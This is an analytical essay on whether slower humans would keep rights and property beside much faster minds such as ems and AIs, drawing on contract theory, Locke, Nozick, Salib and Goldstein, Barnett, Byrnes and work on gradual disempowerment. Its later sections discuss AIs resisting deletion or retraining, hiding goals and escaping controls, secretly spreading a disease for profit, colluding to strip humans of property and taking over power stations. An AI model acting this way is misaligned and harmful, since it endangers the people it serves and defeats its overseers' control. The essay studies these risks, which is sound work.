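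Insurers dislike covering losses that have already begun. People who are healthy now have less reason to pay high premiums than people who are already disabled. Fast minds would likewise have reason to write a policy that covered fast minds who went bankrupt but excluded anyone who was slow from the start. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on equal terms before they knew who would need help, and it is hard to see why self-interested people who already know would accept that.

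Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, since widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. Trust is most valuable when it comes from someone you would otherwise have to guard against, so fast minds might place little value on the trust of a harmless slow person.

Powerful friends may help slow humans more. Andrew Cohen has argued that a contract between two people can give moral standing to a third party that could never sign one. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she treats his dog, Rosko, as mattering in its own right. The retired teacher's fast copy might likewise refuse to deal with anyone who didn't respect the teacher. This protection would last only as long as the copy cared about her, and a fast copy might soon lose interest.

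Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, also holds that such a theory can secure decent treatment for many animals while giving some beings more moral standing than others. He thinks it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects. But if slow people had standing only because fast people were fond of them, their position would be closer to Rosko's than to Jane's.

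### Justice for people with nothing to offer

Allen Buchanan, who defends equal status for all persons, set out the alternative to this view in his 1990 article *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*. If justice is reciprocity, a person has claims on what others produce only if she contributes to it or at least could. Under subject-centred justice, her basic claims depend on facts about her, such as her needs or ability to reason, whether or not she is useful to others.

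Buchanan objects to basing rights on reciprocity partly because a person's ability to contribute depends on how others have arranged society, much as competence depends on surroundings in Wikler's example of the farm and the city. If fast minds build an economy out of one-second contracts, they make slow people unable to contribute, and it would be grossly unfair to then claim that they owe slow people nothing because they don't contribute.

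This shows that fast minds owe slow people a justification for the economy they build, but perhaps not a slower economy. An economy in which everyone could take part at human speed might produce a tiny fraction of what the fast one would. Buchanan accepted in later work that people with greater abilities also have a legitimate interest in a scheme that uses those abilities. Under subject-centred justice, slow people have claims, but we need a further principle to weigh them against those of fast minds.

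Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) starts from people who wouldn't be productive however society was arranged. One of them is Sesha, the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, who can't speak or look after herself but loves music and returns her family's affection. Nussbaum thinks the contract tradition confuses the people who choose the rules of justice with the people the rules are for. In her view, the rules should take account of Sesha's interests even though Sesha can't help choose them. Nussbaum would guarantee everyone a minimum level of ten capabilities, including health, bodily safety, practical reason and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nobody has to earn this guarantee, because she grounds it in human dignity.

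A rich fast society could give slow people health and safety for a trivial sum. Giving them political control is much harder, because fast citizens would have to wait for them to vote, and fast citizens also have a claim to govern their own lives. Nussbaum insists that a society falls short of justice if it leaves anyone below the minimum, however much others gain. When a society can't bring everyone up to the minimum, she calls the choice it faces tragic and asks how to prevent such choices in future. Her view seems right, but fast and slow voters would still have to decide how often to hold elections.

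Immanuel Kant put the idea more starkly in 1785, when he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity, and that whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value. The price of the farmer's field may fall to nothing when the firm finds a better way of cooling. But on this view the farmer himself has a dignity, so the invention can't lower his standing.

Gauthier's followers can answer that Kantians assume what they need to prove. If a fast mind asks why it should respect a human who is no use to it, the Kantian can only reply that the human is a person and that failing to respect him would be wrong. This complaint is fair, but Gauthier's theory has a worse problem. Nicholas Southwood objects that it gives wrongdoers no reason for guilt, only for annoyance at having acted irrationally. If a fast mind cheats a slow human and correctly calculates that he will never find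 out and could do nothing if he did, the theory gives little basis for saying that the fast mind has made even a mistake.

People who keep a promise to someone who is dying usually think they owe it to that person, even though the dying person can no longer reward or punish them. Mutual advantage may explain why strong people so often respect only those who can retaliate. This is a reason to fear for slow people, but it doesn't show that they have no rights.

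### A week among the asteroids

Philosophers in the same tradition have nevertheless put limits on what the fast may take. Suppose a million asteroids are unowned, and an assembly of slow people has just begun a two-year discussion about whether to mine them, share them out or leave some alone. Within a week, fast minds running at 1,000 times human speed have nineteen years of their own time. They study every orbit, plan every flight and register every asteroid as theirs. None of their spacecraft has arrived yet, since thinking faster doesn't shorten the journey.

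Slow people may have thought the asteroids were too plentiful to need owners. Hume observed that people leave water and air in common because there is plenty for everyone, and that defenders of the freedom of the seas argued the same way. But if demand for metal doubled every month, it would grow a billionfold in two and a half years, and the asteroids might be scarce by the time the assembly voted.

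John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by working on them. He held that this gives them an exclusive right, at least where "enough, and as good" is left for others (Smith 2015, *John Locke*). Pomona College's *Locke on Property* lists two further limits. People may not take more than they can use before it goes to waste, a rule that also covers land someone fences in and leaves uncultivated. And a person with a surplus must help those who don't have enough.

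The registered claims meet almost none of these conditions. Filling in a form hardly counts as working on an asteroid, the fast minds have left nothing for anyone else, and most of their million asteroids will lie idle for years. Robert Nozick mocked the requirement to work on a thing by asking whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. Under any of these answers, someone who had only looked at Mars through a telescope would own none of it, because they had done no work there.

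Locke's condition may be too strict, however. Whoever takes the last asteroid leaves none for anyone else, so he may not take it. Whoever takes the second-to-last then leaves nothing that others may take, so he may not take that one either. Nozick saw that the same reasoning applies to every earlier asteroid, so nobody could ever own one. One solution is a quota that lets each person take up to an equal share. Slow people could then claim their shares whenever they were ready, so on this reading Locke's condition does entitle latecomers to a share.

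Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, chose a weaker condition. For him, taking an asteroid is wrong only if it makes others worse off because they can no longer use it, and even then the taker may keep it if he compensates them. It doesn't matter that latecomers have lost the chance to own one. Others are worse off only if they do worse than they would if nobody owned the asteroids. Slow people wouldn't be using the asteroids in that case, and cheap metal might make them better off, so the register would probably be permissible if registering counted as acquiring. Nozick thinks only something like a catastrophe would violate his condition.

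Two of Nozick's examples are more favourable to slow people. In one, taken from Hastings Rashdall, a traveller reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of the others and takes all of it. Nozick's condition forbids this, even though the traveller got there first. If slow people came to need something from the asteroids to survive, the nineteen-year head start would not give the fast minds a right to keep all of it.

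In Nozick's other example, someone finds a substance in a remote place that cures a disease. At first he makes nobody worse off by owning all of it, since nobody else would have found it. But over time it becomes more likely that others would have, and Nozick thinks this might limit the finder's rights, for example by restricting what he can leave to his heirs. He defends time limits on patents in a similar way. If slow people would have reached the asteroids in forty years, the fast minds' rights might end after forty years. That would give the fast minds 40,000 years of their own time, which should be long enough. But the asteroids might already be mined out by then, so the slow people would also need compensation.

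Each fast firm could try to avoid even this by pointing out that a rival would otherwise have taken a particular asteroid the next day. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, found this weakness in Gauthier's version of the condition and thought Nozick's had similar trouble. They imagine a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to an even crueller one. He hasn't made them worse off than they would have been without him. A thousand firms could together take everything, and each could truthfully claim that slow people would have been no better off without that firm. The condition protects latecomers only if we compare their situation with one in which none of the fast minds had got there first.

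Gauthier wanted a condition that governs all conduct, not just the taking of unowned things. His version forbids people to better themselves through dealings that make others worse off, compared with what each would have had if the other were absent. In his example, a fisherman dumps waste in a river and kills the fish of someone living downstream. The polluter doesn't violate the condition, because he would be just as well off if the other man weren't there. The fast minds would likewise want the asteroids even if slow humans didn't exist, so they aren't taking advantage of anyone by taking them. Many people will think the fisherman example refutes the theory.

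Gauthier also allows people to make others worse off when this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Hubin and Lambeth point out that this permits enormous harm to others to prevent a slight loss. Fast minds could often use this exception, because waiting for slow people nearly always makes them slightly worse off than they would be if there were no slow people. Lehning (1990) stresses in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier's condition forbids worsening someone's situation but does not require improving it. Fast minds that mined the whole belt would therefore have no duty under it to share the proceeds.

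Slow people do get something from Gauthier's version. Suppose a slow family eventually lands on an asteroid that a fast firm registered but never touched. The family could have landed there even if the firm had never existed, so it is no better off because of the firm. It therefore hasn't taken advantage of the firm, and the firm has no right to exclude it. *Liberties, Not Rights* similarly argues that the principles of Gauthier and Nozick give people wide freedom to use things but few rights to keep others away. Registration alone would then be worthless. But slow people can't use an asteroid that a faster miner has already removed, and this argument doesn't entitle them to a reserved share.

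Varden (2012) objects more generally that conditions of this kind leave some people subject to the arbitrary will of others, when the point was to let everyone interact as free equals. The fast minds might pay slow people for the asteroids and leave them richer than before. But if the fast minds also decided how much compensation was enough, slow people would still be living on terms that someone else had set.

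### Shares for people who have not yet chosen

Existing law would stop some of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation of celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, so no country could annex the asteroids for its fast minds. The treaty doesn't mention private owners, but many lawyers think it also rules out private title to an asteroid, because states must supervise their companies in space and a title needs a state to recognise it. The register would therefore probably be void. But the United States, Luxembourg and a few other countries let companies own the materials they extract, so the fast minds could still mine every asteroid until nothing was left.

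Under the original scheme in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed has to propose an area big enough for two operations of equal estimated value. An international authority then chooses one half and reserves it, partly for developing countries that can't yet mine for themselves. Fast minds could divide the asteroids into two lists in the same way and let the slow humans' assembly pick one. The assembly wouldn't need to understand the surveys, because if it tossed a coin, it would get half the total value on average, however cunningly the fast minds had drawn up the lists.

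Slow people may need far less than half. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a world economy so large that 5% of it could pay every human $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. They calculate that the economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings, or half a year of growth if it doubled every month. They think that in such a rich world, it would matter much more that the generous gave something than whether they gave 0.1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

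Slow humans also have an argument that doesn't rely on generosity. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk if others built a superintelligent machine, so fairness requires that she get part of the benefit. Her claim is based on the risk others imposed on her, so it would hold even if she never had anything to sell. Someone committed to strict reciprocity could object that bearing a risk is not the same as contributing. But a firm that stores explosives next to her house can't refuse to compensate her merely because she contributed nothing to its business.

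A guaranteed income would give slow people a good life at human speed, but it might not be enough for those who haven't decided whether to stay slow. Someone who takes twenty years to decide may find, when she speeds up, that others own all the energy and metal she would need to build anything. If the law reserved some of both for her, she could take her time over a decision she may be unable to reverse. Without a reserve, she would lose more with each year she waited, and people would rush into brain scans despite having doubts.

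Locke would object to a reserve if it left good asteroids idle for a century while people made up their minds. A trustee could reduce the waste by leasing them to fast minds and saving the rent, but the eventual owner wouldn't get back any metal the tenants had removed. Copying is a worse problem, since it would dilute equal shares of the asteroids just as it would dilute votes and basic incomes. Bostrom and colleagues mention a voting rule under which a new mind takes part of its maker's vote, so that the family's total stays the same. A similar rule for asteroids would let people copy themselves as often as they liked without shrinking the teacher's share.

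Mutual advantage supports such a reserve much more strongly before anyone speeds up than afterwards. Nobody yet knows who will create very advanced AI or who will own it, and most people would rather be sure of a decent share of wealth and control over their own lives than gamble on having everything or nothing. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that nearly everyone would benefit from an arrangement like insurance, which shares out some of the gains. People who may end up slow, or whose children may, can accept it out of self-interest. Once some of them know they are fast, they no longer need the insurance. This is one reason to set property rules for space before the great acceleration begins, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes. The rules should also measure the time allowed for claiming a share in calendar years, not subjective ones.

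## The view that shared law and property would protect slow humans

Fast minds might leave slow people's houses and savings alone, even if they owed slow people nothing, because they would lose more than they gained by taking them. Hume and Gauthier used mutual advantage to work out what people owe one another, but here it serves only to predict how fast minds would behave. That prediction could come true even if those theories of justice are wrong, and a moral right to their property would not guarantee slow people that outcome.

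### Slow people as retirees

Hanson has made the best-known prediction of this kind. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would have to retire soon after ems arrived, but that humans as a group would be rich and get richer fast. They would own much of the em economy at the start and live on the income. Hanson calls them marginalized because they would live far from the em cities and do little of the work. The economist Bryan Caplan finds this word odd. He argues on Econlib (2016) that hardly anyone would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing.

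Retired people already live on what they own, though most couldn't defend it by force. In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about seventy retirees. Many thought that only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees and taking their things, or from invading Mexico to do the same, but Hanson thinks there are economic reasons too. He argues that ems may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems have direct social ties to humans.

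Suppose the retired teacher owns a cottage and some shares. The registry that records her cottage also records the ems' data centres, and the same courts protect both. If the ems cancelled her title because she is slow, an em bank that had lent her money against the cottage would lose its security. Ems that run at 500 times human speed might wonder whether those at 4,000 times would take their property next. Lenders would charge more and owners would spend more on guards, which could easily cost the ems more than the cottage is worth.

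Something like this happened in Portugal when the Inquisition took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, lenders couldn't recover their money from these merchants once they were in prison. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

Hanson's ems would also have a more personal reason to respect slow people's property. He expects an em to retire to a slower speed after a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, that career would take about five weeks. A law that let fast minds take slow minds' property would therefore threaten every working em's own retirement.

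But ems might protect slow ems and rob only biological humans. One of Hanson's readers replied that robots could easily coordinate against humans, because it would be so obvious who belonged to which group. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, much of which he sold. The buyers kept it even after his daughter Mary restored Catholicism. Other landowners had little reason to fear the same treatment, because they were clearly not monks. Shared law protects slow people best when nobody can take their property without damaging the property of fast minds.

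Slow people would need only a tiny part of a fast economy, so fast minds would give up little by leaving it to them. If the economy doubled every month, an amount equal to everything the world produces today would be only 0.024% of output after a year. Over the same year, £1,000 in a fund that kept pace with the economy would grow to about £4 million if its owner spent none of it.

Caplan doesn't believe in such growth, and thinks one-in-a-million odds would be generous even if ems existed. At 30% a year, which would still astonish most economists, the economy would take 32 years to grow that much. In the meantime, humans would need a much larger share, and fast minds would have more to gain by taking it.

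### A safeguard that has to last for thousands of years

Caplan's main objection to the retirement scenario is that fast minds would have so much time to reconsider. In a later post on Econlib, he points out that ems live through millennia in one human year. He estimates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

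His figure needs about a hundred generations in a year. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, a year contains forty generations of 25 years each, and the chance is lower:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

This would not reassure someone planning a thirty-year retirement, because the chance of losing everything over that time would be more than 99%. To keep the chance at 1% a year, each generation of ems could have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of taking everything. Human institutions sometimes protect property for centuries. Merton College, Oxford, has owned land in the Leicestershire village of Kibworth Harcourt since the 1270s, about 750 years. But a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 750 years in nine calendar months.

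Hanson replied that he had not meant to tell people not to worry. He had only called retirement a "reasonable hope", and he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two. Caplan answered that his argument was about the first year of that era.

A better reply to Caplan is that his calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. If Hanson is right about the incentives, they would restrain each generation for the same reasons, and if he is wrong, the robbery would probably come early. Suppose the risk per generation is equally likely to be zero or 1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that humans eventually lose everything never rises above 50%, however many generations pass. That is still a terrible risk, but it comes mostly from our not knowing whether the incentives work, and slow people could learn something about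 that by watching the first few generations. The reply is weaker if the incentives themselves change, and a society that experiences a thousand years in each calendar year will change a great deal.

### Why humans and AIs might both attack

Ems might start out with human friends and a place in human law, but AI agents start out as the property of companies. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think this ownership puts humans in danger. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals after the company deletes or retrains it. It also has a reason to see all humans as a threat, since the police would take the company's side.

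Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side has good reason to disable the other permanently, because the other might otherwise strike back.

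| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever humans do, AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. That order reflects the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser had, that fighting destroys resources, and that it is better for both sides to attack than to be the only side that holds back.

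Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Humans could instead promise not to delete AIs but still make them work. In the model, this can leave obedient AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500, which makes obeying better for the AIs than fighting. But the arrangement would not be stable if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving obedient AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would lose something whenever they kept it.

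Slow people would have the same reason for doubt if fast minds ran the courts. A promise not to take the teacher's cottage would be hard to trust if keeping the promise cost the fast minds money and never benefited them.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who wrongfully injures them. Humans and AIs couldn't protect themselves by signing a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attacker would leave no court to sue it in. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for time on a human's computers.

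In the model, each side gets a payoff of 1 if they make no bargain and 3 if they make one and both keep it. Without courts, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so neither will risk a bargain. If a court makes the cheat compensate the victim, each side gets 2 after a breach, so a side does better by keeping the bargain than by cheating.

A successful attack gains 5,000 but can happen only once. Each side gains 3 from every bargain and trade can go on, so after 1,667 bargains each has gained 5,001.

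| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Under shared law and property rights, AIs that expect humans to trade do best by trading, but AIs that expect an attack still do best by attacking. Peace therefore depends on each side believing that the other wants it, so Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs these rights before AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

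The other two rights support the right to contract. An AI would gain nothing from a bargain if anyone could take its earnings, and if humans could destroy it without legal consequences, their offers would be more like threats. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts can fine it. Salib and Goldstein make no strong claim about whether AIs should vote, and they think rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying would make humans less safe.

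The model says nothing about speed, which makes peace harder to keep. At one bargain a day, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 1,667, or over 4,500 years to minds that run at 1,000 times human speed. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later gains less than earlier ones, trade would simply need more rounds to beat an attack. That is true only if the difference is tiny. If each gain is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth:

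total = gain per bargain ÷ fraction lost per bargain

If each daily bargain brings a gain of 3, all the bargains together are worth 5,000 only if a day's delay reduces the value of a gain by 0.06% or less. In an economy that doubles every month, resources seized today would double too, so a gain tomorrow is worth about 2.3% less than the same gain today. All the bargains together would then be worth only about 130, unless the gains from trading with humans grew as fast as the economy. Billions of people could trade at once, which would increase the gains from trade, but there would also be more property to seize.

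Trade seems to make peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups thought at roughly the same speed, and neither could have wiped out the other with little loss to itself.

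Two sides can also prefer a settlement to a war because war is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. But if fast minds had a 99% chance of winning a war against slow people that destroyed only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting and would have no reason to settle for less. Slow people could then hope for 2% at most. That might be plenty in a hugely richer world, but their share would shrink further as the fast minds' advantage grew.

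### Barnett's case for legal freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett supports much the same policy, with more emphasis on honesty. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any of them could take over the world. These agents would have reason to hide their goals and try to escape, since humans could alter or delete them at any time. Humans would respond by tightening their controls, and the AIs would then get better at deceiving them. Barnett thinks most AIs would do better by pursuing their goals openly if they could own property and make contracts.

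Barnett's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a human and turns to theft, humans may catch it and switch it off, and it will make no more paperclips. If it can earn money, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett adds that humans would lose little from the policy if AIs turned out to share human goals, since such AIs could give their earnings to people. He would also keep some controls on AIs.

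The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared giving AIs property to giving burglars our money so that they won't have to sneak around at night. An AI with property can make more paperclips than one without, but it could make even more by also breaking some other law and getting away with it. In one example particularly relevant to slow humans, an AI has a contract with some humans who are managing their side of it badly, and its net worth would double if they fell ill and died. Byrnes thinks the AI might secretly release a disease even if it had a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught cost it everything, its expected wealth would still rise by 20%.

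Barnett replied that humans also want different things and mostly cooperate because their societies have made fraud and violence unprofitable. Byrnes thinks most humans never look hard for profitable crimes, because they badly want to fit in, and that we shouldn't expect the same of AIs.

Both explanations are probably true of humans. Police deter some people, and most people have never considered a crime such as poisoning a landlord. Human law therefore has to deter only a few people, and it can work even though many thieves get away with it. If AIs lacked the human reluctance to commit such crimes, the law would have to deter all of them by the threat of punishment, and in Byrnes's example it would have to catch more than half of the offenders. Ems are copies of human minds and would presumably share this reluctance at first, so Barnett's argument may apply better to them than to AIs.

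Other fast minds could help to catch a lone offender, since a disease or a fraud might hurt them too. This protection fails if they all stand to gain from the offence. Byrnes suggests that AIs might agree to take everything humans own. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational enemies can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Byrnes thinks the terms would get steadily worse as humans had less to offer, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting.

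### What slow workers could sell

If peace depends on trade, slow people need something to sell, but they don't have to be better at it than fast minds. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could finish her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice would lose $500 in legal fees by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty, although Betty is slower. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice to prepare one.

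The same can be true of a slow technician and an AI. Suppose the AI has one robot and a limited number of computer chips, and can use an hour of a chip's time either to do research or to steer the robot while it repairs servers.

| | Research in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | £500 | 10 | £50 |
| Slow technician | £1 | 1 | £1 |

The AI is better than the technician at both repairs and research, but each repair takes time it could spend on £50 worth of research. If it pays him £20 to do the repair instead, it comes out £30 ahead, and he earns £19 more than he would from research. If the AI became ten times better at research, doing a repair itself would cost it £500, and it could afford to pay him far more. His slowness also matters less in repair work than in most jobs, because the robot has to move at an ordinary speed too.

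Now suppose factories produce chips and robots so quickly that the AI can rent another set, with electricity, for £30 an hour. It no longer has to give up research to get its servers repaired. The extra robot does ten repairs an hour, so each costs £3, and the AI won't pay the technician more than that. He still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but he now earns at most £3 an hour. He can't live on that if his food, heating and rent cost £8 for every hour he works.

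Hanson expects something like this, because em wages would stay close to the cost of hardware. If hardware were cheap, as Gizmodo reports, those wages would be far less than humans need to survive. Something similar happened to horses when farmers bought tractors. Horses could still do some work, but it no longer paid for their hay. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

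Salib and Goldstein accept that human labour might stop being worth its cost, and think this depends on what AIs are short of. If AIs are short of chips, they can pay humans in food, energy or medicine, since humans don't need advanced chips to live. If AIs are short of energy, every human worker they keep alive uses up what they want most. An AI that is better at every job would then prefer to do the work itself, and would have a strong incentive to take over the power stations and let humans starve. A more capable AI might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors, but slow humans would have to survive until it did.

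Salib and Goldstein also say that if humans have nothing left to offer, the rights they propose would no longer make anyone safer, and AIs would do best by seizing what humans own. They say the rights would also make no difference if an AI could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself: "We are dead either way." They think trade could last much longer than most people expect, perhaps because AIs will stay worse at some delicate manual work, or will come to prefer having humans do certain jobs. But they don't claim that it must last, and they suggest that minds which think trillions of times faster than humans might need nothing from us.

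### Living on capital

People, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can own the machines that take over their work. The technician whose wages no longer cover his food could live on dividends from the company that makes the robots. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, considers a world around 2100 in which AIs do basically all the work, while humans own some land or companies and live on the proceeds.

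Capital provides an income only to people who own some. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, and many of them own nothing that would grow with a fast economy. If growth were anything like as fast as Hanson expects, very small holdings would be enough, but people would need to own them before the growth began, because anyone who started with no shares would have to ask for a gift a year later.

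Salib and Goldstein don't think selling resources to AIs could keep the peace for long, because the trade would end once AIs had bought everything they wanted. Slow people could avoid this by renting instead. If a slow person leases a field to a fast firm one year at a time, she still owns the field, and the firm has to renew the lease each year to keep using it.

However, renting the teacher's field doesn't give the firm the same reason to keep her alive. If the firm kills its technician, it loses his work, but if it kills the teacher and takes her field, it still has the field and no longer pays rent. To the firm, a slow person who lives on capital is an expense the law requires it to pay. Capital can therefore replace a slow person's wages without replacing the protection she had when others needed her work.

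The view that shared law would protect slow humans depends on Hanson's argument that fast minds would be afraid to damage the law that protects their own property. Caplan thinks it would be silly to pity the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars, and he is right about shareholders today. Their shares are safe because courts will enforce their rights, and because millions of other people rely on the same courts to protect their pensions and houses.

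Slow shareholders would be safest if fast minds came to rely on the courts in the same way while they still needed human workers. In the future that AXRP describes, AIs and humans work together for a few decades, each better at some things, and the AIs join the human system of property during that time. By the time human labour is worthless, the AIs' savings depend on the same titles and contracts as everyone else's. If human work lost its value within a year or two, as in Hanson's scenario, slow people would have little time to bring fast minds into that system. They would perhaps have time to write one new set of laws, but not to revise it.

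## The view that legal rights would lose their force

A title deed protects its owner only as long as somebody will enforce it. The retired teacher's name could stay in the land register for years after there was no official left who would evict a trespasser for her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people might lose control of their civilisation, distinguishes formal authority of this kind from effective influence. People often hand decisions to others but keep the power to take them back, as a client does with a lawyer. The paper calls a loss of influence permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring it.

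Writers who expect slow people's legal rights to lose their force give three reasons. Institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them. Owners may lose control of capital that moves too fast for them to follow. Or fast minds may not care about slow people at all, in which case even a tiny expense on their behalf would be too much. Any of these arguments could be wrong without affecting the other two.

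### Institutions that stop needing people

The first danger is what Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors (2025) call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions stop needing people. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mostly because they couldn't run without them. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a shop, and without trying because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. The paper is about AI in general, and its argument requires only that AIs be cheaper and better than people at most jobs, not that they be a thousand times faster or want power.

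Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, which she usually earns by doing work that somebody wants. If fast minds do the work for less, firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Employers will also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which will make those people less useful and lead to their being replaced sooner.

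Slow people might still be richer than ever for a while, living on dividends or state benefits, even as their share of all spending shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because fast minds outbid them for land and energy. Human customers might also become too small a market for anyone to maintain the supply chains they depend on.

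Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets most of its money from taxing fast firms loses much of its reason to keep citizens healthy and educated. Rulers know that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines that always obey would remove that restraint. Fast minds that drafted and interpreted the law could also make it so complicated that no slow person could use it without a fast lawyer. The teacher would still have the right to sue but couldn't tell whether she had a case.

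David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects citizens without jobs to have plenty of time to protest, which would be their only way to get a larger share of what machines produce. A government might then restrict their freedom because it could no longer function if they all used it.

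States that live on oil are the usual evidence for this. Their rulers depend less on taxing citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them. Norway also has a great deal of oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found oil in 1969. These cases suggest that a government can keep people comfortable without needing their taxes, and that the institutions a country has before it finds oil matter a lot. They are a mild test, though, because all these governments still rely on human police, clerks and soldiers.

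The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. Fast minds could spread ideas that were ruinous for slow people without being harmed themselves. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land while the society around it comes to see this as criminally decadent, since the same land and energy could run perhaps millions of virtual minds. Members of that society could reach this view without hating the family, if they were persuaded that resources should go to super-beneficiaries, who would gain more well-being from them.

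Slow people's own culture might flourish in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which they describe as in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within the states around them. Slow people could likewise write better novels than we do, but fast minds might never read them.

Each of these systems may correct the others, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. But companies can also influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and attitudes to smoking. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes fast firms and pays every slow person an income, it prevents their poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that doesn't need them.

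### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from an online forum, accepts that human wages would disappear but not that all humans would lose power. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition from easily made copies may keep those wages near subsistence, and governments could tax them heavily anyway. Power might then become very concentrated, but the essay finds no good explanation of how competition would force a few dozen heads of governments and companies to give up their power. These leaders could ask truthful AIs what was about to happen, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The writer guesses that well-behaved AI is about ten times more likely to leave a few humans with nearly all the power than to leave all humans powerless.

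This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is little comfort to the teacher, who doesn't run a government or an AI company. Most slow people's rights could lose their force while a few slow people became enormously powerful.

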